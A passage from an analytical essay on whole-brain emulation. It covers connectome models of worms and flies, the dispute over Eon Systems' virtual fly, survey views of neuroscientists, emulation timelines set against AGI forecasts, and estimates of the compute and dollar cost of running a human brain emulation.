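A fairer measure is the model's accuracy across all 164 predictions the team could check, which was 91%, or 84% without the 106-type experiment. That is remarkable for a model with one adjustable number. But the model did badly on neurons that inhibit others, because its neurons are silent until excited, which leaves no activity to inhibit. It also failed on a neuron that appears to work through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act well beyond a single synapse.

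| Minimal emulation | BAAIWorm | Fly model of Shiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, verified connectome | Real wiring, with fitted synapses | Real wiring, with some errors from automated detection |
| Roughly the whole body | 136 of 300 neurons, plus muscles | Central brain only |
| Diverse cell types | Five measured neurons stand in for the rest | All neurons identical except for their transmitter |
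| Full plasticity | None | None |
| Neurons in compartments | Yes | No, each neuron is a point |
| Interacting neuromodulators | None | None |

Both models are frozen.

### The fly that Eon said it had uploaded

In March 2026 Eon Systems, the company that scans mouse brain tissue, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation research, reports that Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote that viewers were seeing "a copy of a biological brain" and that the question for the mouse was now "one of scale, not of kind".

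The company's technical account, published a few days later, was much more modest. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a system built from published parts. The brain is the 2024 model, whose lead author now works at Eon. The body, NeuroMechFly, comes from a separate research group and has 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, software passes the virtual fly's sensations to the brain model and passes the activity of a few descending neurons back to the body. Descending neurons carry commands from brain to body, and a real fly has more than 1,000 of them. In the virtual fly, activity in two types triggers turning, activity in another triggers walking forward, and activity in MN9 triggers feeding.

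The Eon team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. The leg movements come from controllers previously trained to imitate a walking fly. A model of the visual system is also connected, but Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Eon warns against taking the result as proof that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

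Neuroscientists outside the company objected mostly to the word "uploaded". *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain could control the body without a model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and reports that some researchers accused Eon of gross misrepresentation. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and takes uploading seriously, said he had told the company not to claim it had uploaded a fly unless it had very good evidence.

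Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington responded with an experiment, described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Her team connected the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to link the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs, and the combined system learned to walk. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network connected to the body this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

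Brunton's experiment shows that realistic walking is very poor evidence for a realistic brain. It doesn't undermine the 2024 results on feeding, where shuffling the connection strengths did ruin the behaviour. Eon could run the same check on its embodied fly by scrambling the brain and seeing whether the fly still finds its food. Until Eon does this, the good evidence that the wiring matters comes from the 2024 paper. Wissner-Gross's remark about the mouse is also wrong on an important point, because a mouse that learns differs in kind from a model whose synapses never change.

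### A model the size of a human brain

In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as in a human brain. According to Schons, the simulation used 14,000 graphics processors and ran 120 times slower than real time, so it took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity.

The wiring was mostly guesswork, because the team estimated it from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and MRI is far too coarse to show synapses. The team also gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has. We can learn something about computers from the result, but almost nothing about the researcher's mind, because the data did not include his memories.

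### Can anyone infer function from structure?

The most reliable way to set the neurons' parameters would be to record the activity of every neuron in the living brain. Schons calculates that recording every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion data points a second. The best optical methods record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, which is about 1/860,000 of that rate, and these methods require surgery and genetic engineering. Most of a human emulation's parameters will therefore have to come from the scan, combined with general knowledge about each type of cell.

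Surgeons sometimes cool a patient so deeply that the brain's electrical activity stops. *Structural brain preservation* reports that this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. Some avalanche victims have recovered from the same state. Whatever holds a memory must therefore survive without ongoing activity, which is evidence that the information an emulation needs is in the brain's structure.

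This shows that the information is physically there, but emulation needs more than that. A scan captures only the features that someone chose to stain for, while a cooled brain keeps all its molecules. A cooled brain also restarts using its own biological machinery, whereas engineers would have to write the rules for an emulation themselves.

Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time, measured the effect on others across 23,433 pairs, and found that signals often travelled differently from what the connectome predicted. This is partly because neurons also release neuropeptides, which reach cells the neurons don't touch. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found that no worm model includes them.

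Ordinary recordings don't settle the matter either. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or both may be following a third. To find out, an experimenter has to switch one on and see whether the other responds. A fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, far too many to test, but only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues propose testing only those pairs, about two million in all. Their plan assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on one another. The worm results contradict that assumption, though the worm relies unusually heavily on signals between neurons that share no synapse, and a fly or a human may rely on them less.

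Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring function from structure is an unsolved problem. They propose recording the activity of a small animal's whole brain, testing its neurons by switching them on and off, and then mapping the same animal's connectome and molecules. With data from enough animals, researchers could learn which structures go with which behaviour and apply what they learn to brains they can't record.

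This plan seems likely to work for firing, since neurons of one type tend to behave alike and molecular labels can identify the type. It is much less convincing for learning rules, because a recording of a few minutes or hours contains little information about changes that take days, and a fish larva may not learn by the same rules as a human cortex.

### What neuroscientists think

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists this question between August and October 2024. Of the 312 responses, 33 came from researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 from people listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. The response rates for the two groups were 12.1% and 7.3%, and about three-quarters of those who started the survey finished it.

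Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths. Fewer (45.6%) thought it possible in principle to extract a specific memory from a perfect static map of a brain, down to its molecules, while 32.1% disagreed. Most also thought that extracting a memory would require at least some information about the types and locations of individual molecules, which a connectome alone doesn't include.

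Respondents then considered an animal with a perfectly preserved brain. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that the brain's structure, together with recordings from *other* members of the species, would in theory be enough to create an emulation with the animal's long-term memories. With recordings from the same animal, the figure rose to 62%. The 40% estimate is the relevant one for humans, because nobody can make such recordings of a whole human brain.

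On the easier question of whether a preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some memories, the median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median was 30% among memory specialists and 50% among the others, though there were so few specialists that the difference could be due to chance.

The median respondent gave a 50% chance of emulating a worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. More than nine in ten of those invited did not respond, so these are the views of people willing to spend 20 minutes on a survey about memory. They are still the best available evidence that the profession considers the idea neither absurd nor established.

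### How slightly wrong learning rules could change a person

An error in the firing equations would probably show up quickly, as a seizure or a lack of neural activity. An error in the learning rules could go unnoticed for weeks, because the emulation would wake up with the right memories and manner and only gradually become less like the original person.

Drugs give some idea of what this might look like. Benzodiazepines impair the formation of new memories. Dopamine helps the brain learn from reward, and some Parkinson's patients who take drugs that mimic it become compulsive gamblers. They often stop gambling when they come off the drug. On the first day of treatment, these patients' connectomes are essentially the same as the day before. An emulation with slightly wrong dopamine rules might be in a similar state permanently.

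Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose a model strengthens one class of synapse by 1% too much each day. If nothing corrected the error, after a year those synapses would be about 38 times as strong as they should be (1.01³⁶⁵ ≈ 38). Real brains have processes that bring overly strong synapses back towards normal. A model would need these processes too, and their parameters could also be wrong.

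People probably differ more in their wiring than in their learning rules. If so, researchers may need to work out most of the rules only once and then adjust them for each person's genes.

This kind of error complicates the argument about competition because it might not make an emulation less employable. An emulation that was colder or more single-minded than the person scanned could be an excellent worker. The people who would lose are the original, who wanted to survive, and anyone counting on emulations to carry human values into the future.

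### How anyone could check

Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard tests. They want models to predict brain activity, reproduce behaviour in a body, and reproduce the effects of deliberate interference. Carboncopies has called for agreed success criteria since the dispute over the fly, and Eon says it is drafting its own framework.

Flies could provide an early test of whether an emulation reproduces a particular individual. Even genetically identical flies differ in habits that last for days, such as a tendency to turn left or right. A team could measure this tendency in 20 flies, scan them, and give the scans to modellers who don't know which fly is which. If the emulations turned the same way as their originals much more often than chance, the models would be capturing differences between individuals. With mice, the team could teach each animal a different maze and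 check whether its emulation followed the same route.

A human test could work similarly. Before the scan, the person would write down memories that appear in no diary or email and keep them sealed from the engineers. An emulation should recall many of them, while a chatbot could only guess. Character is harder to test, because even a good copy would not behave exactly like the original. The person could take the same set of tests several times in the years before the scan. Testers could then check whether the emulation's results differed from the person's by more than the person's own results had varied over those years.

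None of this tests learning over the long run. To see how an emulation develops over ten years, someone has to run it for ten subjective years, and by then there is no original left to compare it with. If the emulation said it felt like the same person, that would be weak evidence, since people whose personality changes after a brain injury often don't notice. The first people scanned would have to rely mainly on results from animals, because no human emulation would yet have run long enough to show how one develops.

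## Whether emulation would come before or after human-level AI

Under Premise 2, emulation has to arrive while humans still have wealth or influence to defend, so it matters a great deal whether human-level AI comes first and, if it does, by how long.

### Dates for emulation

Schons thinks a well-validated emulation of a fly-sized brain could exist within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. He thinks either project could easily cost ten times as much, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would put the human one as late as the end of the century.

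The price for a human is lower than the $100 billion that Schons expects the first human connectome alone to cost with today's equipment, so it presumably depends on microscopes getting cheaper over two decades.

Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because nobody can collect enough data from a single brain. He gives no date for a personal emulation, so for anyone who hopes to survive by being scanned, the late 2040s is the earliest date for a preliminary step.

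The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 were much less hopeful, with a median date of about 2125 for a human emulation. Progress on animal emulations should soon start to show which view is more accurate. Schons's schedule needs a working fly or fish emulation by about 2034, while the median neuroscientist gave even a worm emulation only a 50% chance by 2045. In October 2024, forecasters answering Metaculus' *By 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded* gave a 30% chance of a worm emulation that satisfies leading computational neuroscientists.

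### Dates for AI

Most AI forecasts concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but forecasters define it differently, and some of the earliest dates are for something narrower.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, brought its dates forward three times in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) after adding new methods, such as extrapolating from how much AI speeds up engineers' work.

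The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

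Some readers of the METR estimate made more cautious forecasts. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the data behind fast forecasts in general. Many of these forecasts extrapolate from benchmarks that measure how long a human would take to do the tasks an AI can complete. Naam argues that the work AI does inside OpenAI and Google is messier than the benchmark tasks, and that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

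The slowest well-known forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. In a survey in April and May 2026, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century at all. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which in October predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to say whether the prediction came true.

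Between these extremes, Metaculus forecasters in late October 2026 expected the first general AI system in November 2030. In July they had expected it in October 2032. To count, a system must, among other things, pass a long adversarial Turing test and assemble a model car. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he thought it could be five to ten years away.

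| Source | Date of forecast | What it predicts | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | October 2026 | AGI, with no precise definition | 2028–2029 |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 (range 2028–2036) |
| Expert panel, in Lee | April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at most non-physical work | 2050 |
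| Schons | 2026 | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later |
| Surveyed neuroscientists | 2024 | Human emulation | About 2125 |

Emulation comes first only if the slowest AI forecast and the fastest emulation forecast are both about right. There are reasons to doubt the slow AI forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less, while company leaders were only a little too optimistic. A good record over 18 months doesn't guarantee a good forecast for 2027, and company leaders have reasons to sound confident. But even if Naam is right about 2027, human-level AI could take until 2040 and still come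 before Schons's optimistic date for emulation.

The two dates also depend on each other. Emulation needs AI to trace and proofread neurons, so if AI stalls, emulation will probably be late too.

### Hanson's bets

Robin Hanson has twice bet that emulation will come first. His more recent bet, against the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett, is that emulations will come before purpose-built AGI. It will be settled when US labour force participation falls to 10%. Barnett put the question to Metaculus forecasters in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and in October 2024 the 71 who had answered gave Hanson a 3% chance. Two years later, on the closely related question of whether mind uploading will happen before AGI, 92 Metaculus forecasters gave it a 0.5% chance.

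Neither man is likely to collect soon. Economists surveyed for Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* predicted a participation rate of around 58%, which is low by recent standards but far from the threshold. Metaculus forecasters expect about 40% of the US population to have jobs even five years after AGI.

The earlier bet, against Joshua Fox, has a more detailed test. It is settled when non-biological minds of at least human level first routinely control more computing power than ordinary human brains do, with brains measured by their equivalent in computer operations. If emulations control most of the non-biological minds' share at that point, Fox pays Hanson the current value of $3,000 invested in an S&P 500 fund when the bet was made. Otherwise Hanson pays Fox. In borderline cases they will ask whether the winning AI is closer to a copy of the cell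 connections in one particular brain or to the general algorithms in AI journals. Today's language models are clearly closer to the general algorithms.

Hanson's main reason was that complicated things are hard to rebuild from scratch. Bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes have accumulated a huge number of small adjustments to their surroundings, so people usually do better to adapt them than to start again. The human mind is among the most intricately adapted systems, and the world economy is adapted to it. Hanson therefore expected any new kind of mind that could inherit all this detail to have a large advantage.

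Hanson's reasoning has held up better than the conclusion he drew from it. AI developers also avoided rebuilding the mind's contents from scratch, by training models on human writing, which holds a vast amount of the detail he had in mind. Two of his own examples, languages and legal codes, are largely available as text. Text leaves out most of what any one person knows, but drafting a contract for an employer requires knowledge of the law and the language far more than anyone's childhood memories.

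Training also removed the advantage Hanson had claimed for emulation in 1994, that copying a mind doesn't require understanding it. Developers don't write a language model's abilities by hand, and they only partly understand how it works. Like emulation, training offers a way to get a mind without a theory of minds, but it doesn't require scanning a brain.

Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, lists three things Hanson thought emulation required: fast, cheap computers; fast, cheap brain scanners; and good models of brain cells. He expected all three later this century. Purpose-built AI mainly needed the computers, so it benefited immediately as they got cheaper, while emulation still required the other two. Belkin, in *Lena, or the road not taken*, says a sensible futurist a quarter of a century ago would have bet against either technology arriving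 in their lifetime. Since then, digital intelligence has come from machine learning rather than brain measurement.

Hanson also argues that there would still be work for emulations whenever they appeared. He thinks it very unlikely that one team will suddenly invent a machine that can do nearly everything, and expects many separate tools to take over tasks gradually. This argument may hold if Naam is right about how slowly AI handles real research work, but it supports a place for emulations in the economy and has little bearing on whether they come first. Hanson said in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality* that the scenario in his book may never happen.

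AI progress could still stall. In April, according to Tom's Guide, Hassabis named learning continuously from new experience as one of the problems left to solve. Emulation might get around this problem, since brains learn continuously, but only if the emulation also reproduced the changes that learning makes in the brain.

Any learning rules that neuroscientists worked out would also reach AI developers long before anyone had emulated a whole brain. A commenter on the forecasting question *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* makes a similar point, drawing on an essay by the AI researcher Steve Byrnes. Neurons didn't evolve to be easy to copy, and they probably affect one another through many side channels that engineers would have to find and check. For emulation to come first, someone would have to finish that work before anyone else used the same knowledge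 to build a different kind of brain-inspired AI.

### If AI builds the emulations

Most likely, human-level AI will arrive first and people will use it to build emulations. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition estimates that building them would take at least about a year, even with superintelligent AI.

AI would speed up any work done on a computer. Tracing neurons and proofreading the results, which dominated past connectome budgets, would become nearly free. AI could also choose better experiments, design microscopes and robots, and write faster simulation software. The remaining work is mostly biology and manufacturing, and much of it has to happen in order. Researchers need some understanding of the brain's learning rules before they can learn much from testing a mouse emulation, and they need a working mouse emulation before they scan a person's brain in a procedure that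 kills the person.

To find the learning rules by experiment, a laboratory would grow neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a controlled way, fix them after a set time and measure their molecules. Measuring a neuron destroys it, so each neuron shows the effect of one stimulus at one moment. Neurons take one to three months to mature. A laboratory with enough money can grow millions at once, but if the first batch shows that the researchers asked the wrong question, they have to wait another one to three months for the next. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed, but the memo estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion.

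The alternative is to simulate synapses molecule by molecule. With current methods, each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, but it shows every molecule at every moment instead of a single snapshot. AI can do little to make a neuron mature faster, but it might find far cheaper ways to simulate one. A much better AI could save the most time in this part of the project.

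The next step would be to emulate at least one mouse. The memo's optimistic estimate is two months for each round of building, testing and correcting. A careful team might then emulate monkeys.

More microscopes would make the human scan faster, but the chemical preparation would still take several weeks. By the memo's method, a three-month scan would need 64,000 microscopes, four times as many as a one-year scan. The world makes only a few hundred suitable microscopes a year, by the memo's rough estimate, so someone would have to set up factories while biologists were still working on mice.

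The memo's estimates for these steps add up to about six months if simulation largely works, everything succeeds on the first attempt and somebody spends around $10 billion. It concludes that, more realistically, the project could easily take more than a year.

Even that may be too short, because errors in the learning rules show up slowly. A fast computer might run a year of an emulated mouse's life in less than a year, but the real mice to compare it with still live at normal speed. Researchers could begin recording real mice now, because if they wait for AI to arrive, a year of comparison data will still take a year to collect.

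Schons is more sceptical about acceleration in general. He expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across a pipeline of dozens of interdependent steps. The slow parts involve handling tissue, and many of the skills take years of practice at the bench. New findings could also make the task harder, for example by showing that a good model of a neuron needs hundreds of molecular labels rather than a few.

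A simple formula shows where he and the memo differ. Suppose the project would take T years without advanced AI, that a fraction p of this time has to pass at the speed of biology, and that AI makes everything else s times as fast. The project then takes

T × (p + (1 − p)/s)

Schons's date of the late 2040s is about 22 years after 2026. If AI cannot shorten 30% of that time, the project takes 6.6 years even if AI makes the rest instantaneous. The project could finish in one year only if the part AI cannot shorten were under 5%.

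The true fraction is probably small, because most of the 22 years go to raising money, training people and doing one thing at a time in a very small field, rather than to waiting for neurons to grow. A rich economy full of capable AI could do much of that work in parallel. Surprises could make the fraction larger, since each one may send the team back to a step that takes months. A year seems possible, but several years seem more likely.

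Forecasters are even more doubtful. In October 2026, 85 Metaculus forecasters gave a 4.5% chance that human mind uploading will have happened five years after AGI, up from 1% in a November 2025 copy of the same question (Aldred, 2024, *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?*). The memo's estimate is a minimum for a well-funded project with superintelligent help, and the first AGI may be much less capable than a superintelligence. Metaculus forecasters expect about 28 months between a weak form of AGI and superintelligence. Somebody must also want emulations enough to pay for them, and a government must allow a procedure that kills the patient.

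### What a late arrival rules out

Some plans rely on emulated researchers to make AI safe, or on emulated copies of trusted people to oversee it. These plans fail if building the emulations requires AI first. By the time the first emulated researcher started work, AI would have been doing research for a year or more, and its developers would already have made many of the decisions that the researcher was supposed to influence. The plans could still work if governments held AI back for long enough.

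Someone who wants to be living as an emulation in 2200 has much less reason to care whether the technology arrives in 2035 or 2070. The delay matters to them because of what humans might lose in the meantime.

Wealth is the easiest loss to put numbers on. If human wealth grows at a rate r each year and the whole economy at a faster rate g, then after n years humans hold

((1 + r)/(1 + g))ⁿ

of the share they started with. Metaculus forecasters expect the world economy to be growing by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI. If human wealth grew by only 2% a year, humans would keep 77% of their original share after five years but less than 8% after fifty. In absolute terms they would still be richer than before, and perhaps easily able to pay for scans, but they would have far less say over what everyone else did. Humans who owned shares in AI companies could keep pace with the economy or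 outgrow it, in which case waiting would cost them little.

Money is only useful if courts or some other authority still enforce property rights against owners and machines much more capable than the people claiming those rights. Humans would also need enough control over AI to have it carry out a project that benefits them and perhaps nobody else, and enough political power to keep emulation legal. People who die during the wait and have their brains preserved depend on others for all of this, because they can't vote, bargain or check that anyone is maintaining their storage.

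If AI comes first, humans have to keep their wealth and their authority over AI for at least a year, and possibly for decades, without help from emulation. Whatever protects them during that period might continue to protect them afterwards, in which case they would not need emulation to avoid being displaced.

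## What an emulation would cost to run, compared with AI

Premise 3 is that emulations can work at a cost near AI's. A scan is a one-off expense, but an emulation costs money to run for as long as it exists. The best available estimate on current hardware is about $40,000 per hour of subjective time, which is far too much for almost any job. That figure could fall a long way before anyone builds an emulation. But cheaper chips would also make AI cheaper, so emulations could become affordable without getting any closer to AI's cost.

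### How much computing a brain model needs

The simplest way to run a brain model is to advance it in small steps of time, updating every neuron and every synapse at each step. The number of operations per second is then

(N × a + S × b) ÷ Δt

where N is the number of neurons, S the number of synapses, a and b the operations needed to update one of each, and Δt the length of a step. Zanichelli and colleagues work through a "moderately complex" model in which each neuron has five compartments and each synapse has short-term plasticity. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a neuron takes about 345 operations per step and a synapse about 8. For 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, that comes to

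(86 × 10⁹ × 345 + 170 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

Synapses account for 98% of the total, because there are about 2,000 of them for every neuron.

Synapses also take up most of the memory. At 16 bytes per synapse, the model needs about 2.7 petabytes, near the top of the 1 to 3 petabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a human brain. Published estimates of the number of synapses run from 100 to 1,000 trillion. At the upper end, the same model would need 16 petabytes.

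The required level of detail is a much larger uncertainty. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on how much biology a model has to include. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that full realism might take hundreds of compartments per neuron. Their model also leaves out long-term plasticity, so 10¹⁹ operations per second would only be enough to run an emulation that can't learn long-term.

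### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that many AI companies use, can do about 67 trillion ordinary operations per second. By that measure, the model needs 209,000 of them. Each has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 34,000 would be enough to store the synapses. But a chip has to fetch a synapse's state from memory before updating it. Fetching 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second means moving 27 million terabytes every second. An H100 can move about three terabytes a second, so the model would need nine million chips, and most of their arithmetic circuits would be idle.

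This mismatch is getting worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has improved about threefold, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold.

The largest simulations so far have run into the same limits. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses, run on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation sustained 24 quadrillion operations per second, about 1% of the peak capacity of the 18,432 machines it used. Much of the difficulty came from communication, because each time a neuron fires, the program has to send messages to thousands of other neurons, many of them on other machines. The average message was 357 bytes, but network links work efficiently only with messages of several thousand bytes. Feng's team got round this by bundling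 messages going the same way and by sending some before they were needed, which was possible because real signals take time to travel along an axon.

The team also saved memory with a method that would not work for an emulation. Its program can regenerate a neuron's synapses from a random-number formula each time the neuron fires, instead of storing them. In a test on part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. The method works because the model's synapses are random and never change, but a scanned person's synapses are specific to that person and have to change whenever the person learns something.

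Event-driven simulation helps more. Most neurons fire only about once a second, so in most steps nothing happens at most synapses. An event-driven program leaves a synapse alone until a spike arrives, then calculates how its state has changed since the previous spike. This takes about 100 operations per spike, compared with 80,000 per second for constant updating. Memory traffic falls by a factor of about 2,000, from 27 exabytes a second to between 10 and 15 petabytes a second. The savings shrink when neurons fire more often. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Fudan simulation ran 65 times slower than real time when its neurons fired 7 times a second, and 119 times slower when they fired 30 times a second.

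Event-driven simulation updates synapses only when it needs to, but the machine still has to store all of them. Its size therefore depends mainly on its memory.

### From chips to dollars

The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition estimates how much it would cost to meet these requirements. The memo is a forum post written with help from the language model Claude, and Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the rough estimates behind the cost figure. The memo's starting figures agree with those of Zanichelli and colleagues because they come from the same data, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

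The memo assumes an event-driven program and roughly doubles its memory estimate to allow for long-term plasticity. It then reduces the total by storing many numbers at half precision and deleting the weakest synapses (pruning). Its central case needs about two petabytes of memory, which would take roughly 20,000 H100s. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour.

| Case in the memo | Memory | H100s | Cost per hour at real-time speed | Compared with a $200-an-hour professional |
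|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 | 400 times |
| Moderate pruning | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 | 200 times |
| Heavy pruning | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 | 100 times |

Nobody has tested pruning on a detailed brain model, and the weakest synapses might matter, so $80,000 is at least as defensible an estimate as $40,000. In the central case, the 40 million H100-equivalents forecast to exist worldwide by the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, if nobody used the chips for anything else.

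Running an emulation faster would make each subjective hour cheaper, because the same machine would produce more hours of thought. According to the memo, an emulation could run at five times real time, which would cut the cost to $8,000 per subjective hour, or 40 times the professional's rate. By its estimate, each of the 20,000 chips handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. A simulation step lasts 100 microseconds at real-time speed and 20 at five times real time, which leaves 9 for everything else. At ten times, a step would last only 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. At a hundred times, it would last one microsecond, less than the 1.07 microseconds Feng and colleagues measured for a single hop across LineShine's network.

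Even five times real time looks too fast on the memo's own figures. Memory traffic would rise to 50–75 petabytes a second, while the 20,000 chips could move at most 60 and, by the memo's estimate, scattered reads would achieve only 10–30% of that maximum. Real-time speed just about fits within that limit, but five times real time would fit only if pruning also removed most of the traffic. So $8,000 is best treated as optimistic. Emulations that think thousands of times faster than people, as in Moravec's story, would need a very different kind of machine.

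An emulation's cost has to fall 40-fold to match the professional's if it runs at five times real time, or 200-fold if it runs at real time. That takes between five and eight halvings, since five halvings cut the cost 32-fold and eight cut it 256-fold.

That may not take very long. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator, which had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004, with today's El Capitan, which has 5.4 petabytes. Memory therefore grew 540-fold in about 20 years, doubling roughly every 2.2 years. If the cost of running an emulation halved at that pace, it would match the cost of the professional in 12 to 17 years. This is only a rough guide, because both were record-breaking machines and their memory sizes are weak evidence about price. But if the first human emulation arrives in the late 2040s, as Schons optimistically expects, ten halvings by then would bring $40,000 down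 to about $40. The high running cost is a strong objection to plans that need emulations soon, but it gives little reason to doubt that emulations could eventually work as cheaply as people do now.

### What else could lower the cost

The $40,000 figure already includes the savings from event-driven simulation, and it assumes general-purpose chips. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the layout of a brain, keep synapses next to the circuits that use them and work only when a spike arrives. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) reports a gain in performance from running the fruit fly's wiring on Intel's Loihi 2 chip.

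Neuromorphic hardware is still far from the scale of a human brain. Hala Point, a large system at Sandia National Laboratories, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 such systems to hold a human brain's neurons and more than 1,300 to hold its synapses. Lu and colleagues say the brain's irregular long-range connections would cause problems on neuromorphic machines too.

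Simpler neuron models would reduce the arithmetic. A point neuron, the simplest common type, needs at most about 40 operations per millisecond, while the five-compartment neuron needs about 3,450. Neurons account for most of the arithmetic in an event-driven program, and their share alone would fully occupy about 2,300 H100s at real-time speed. Each subjective hour would therefore cost at least about $4,600, however cheap memory becomes, unless someone simplifies the neurons or builds better chips. Point neurons would lower that minimum to about $50, but they leave out whatever the separate branches of a neuron compute.

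Another option is to leave out parts of the brain. The cerebellum, best known for coordinating movement, contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so removing it would eliminate most of the arithmetic for neurons. But it would barely reduce the memory needed, because cerebellar neurons have few synapses. One model of the human cerebellum had 5.4 trillion synapses, about 3% of the total for the brain. The emulation might also lose abilities that depend on the cerebellum.

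A model can go further and replace whole populations of neurons with equations for their average activity. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of such models, argues that they are needed because simulations of individual spikes still take a lot of computation and are hard to fit to a particular subject. Averages may be good enough for studying how a drug affects the brain, but they are a poor basis for emulating a specific person, since memories probably depend on which synapses are strong, and averaging removes that information.

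### Distilling an emulation into a neural network

The largest savings might come from distillation, a standard method in machine learning. Engineers run an expensive model, the teacher, and train a smaller network, the student, to give the same responses. Here the emulation would be the teacher.

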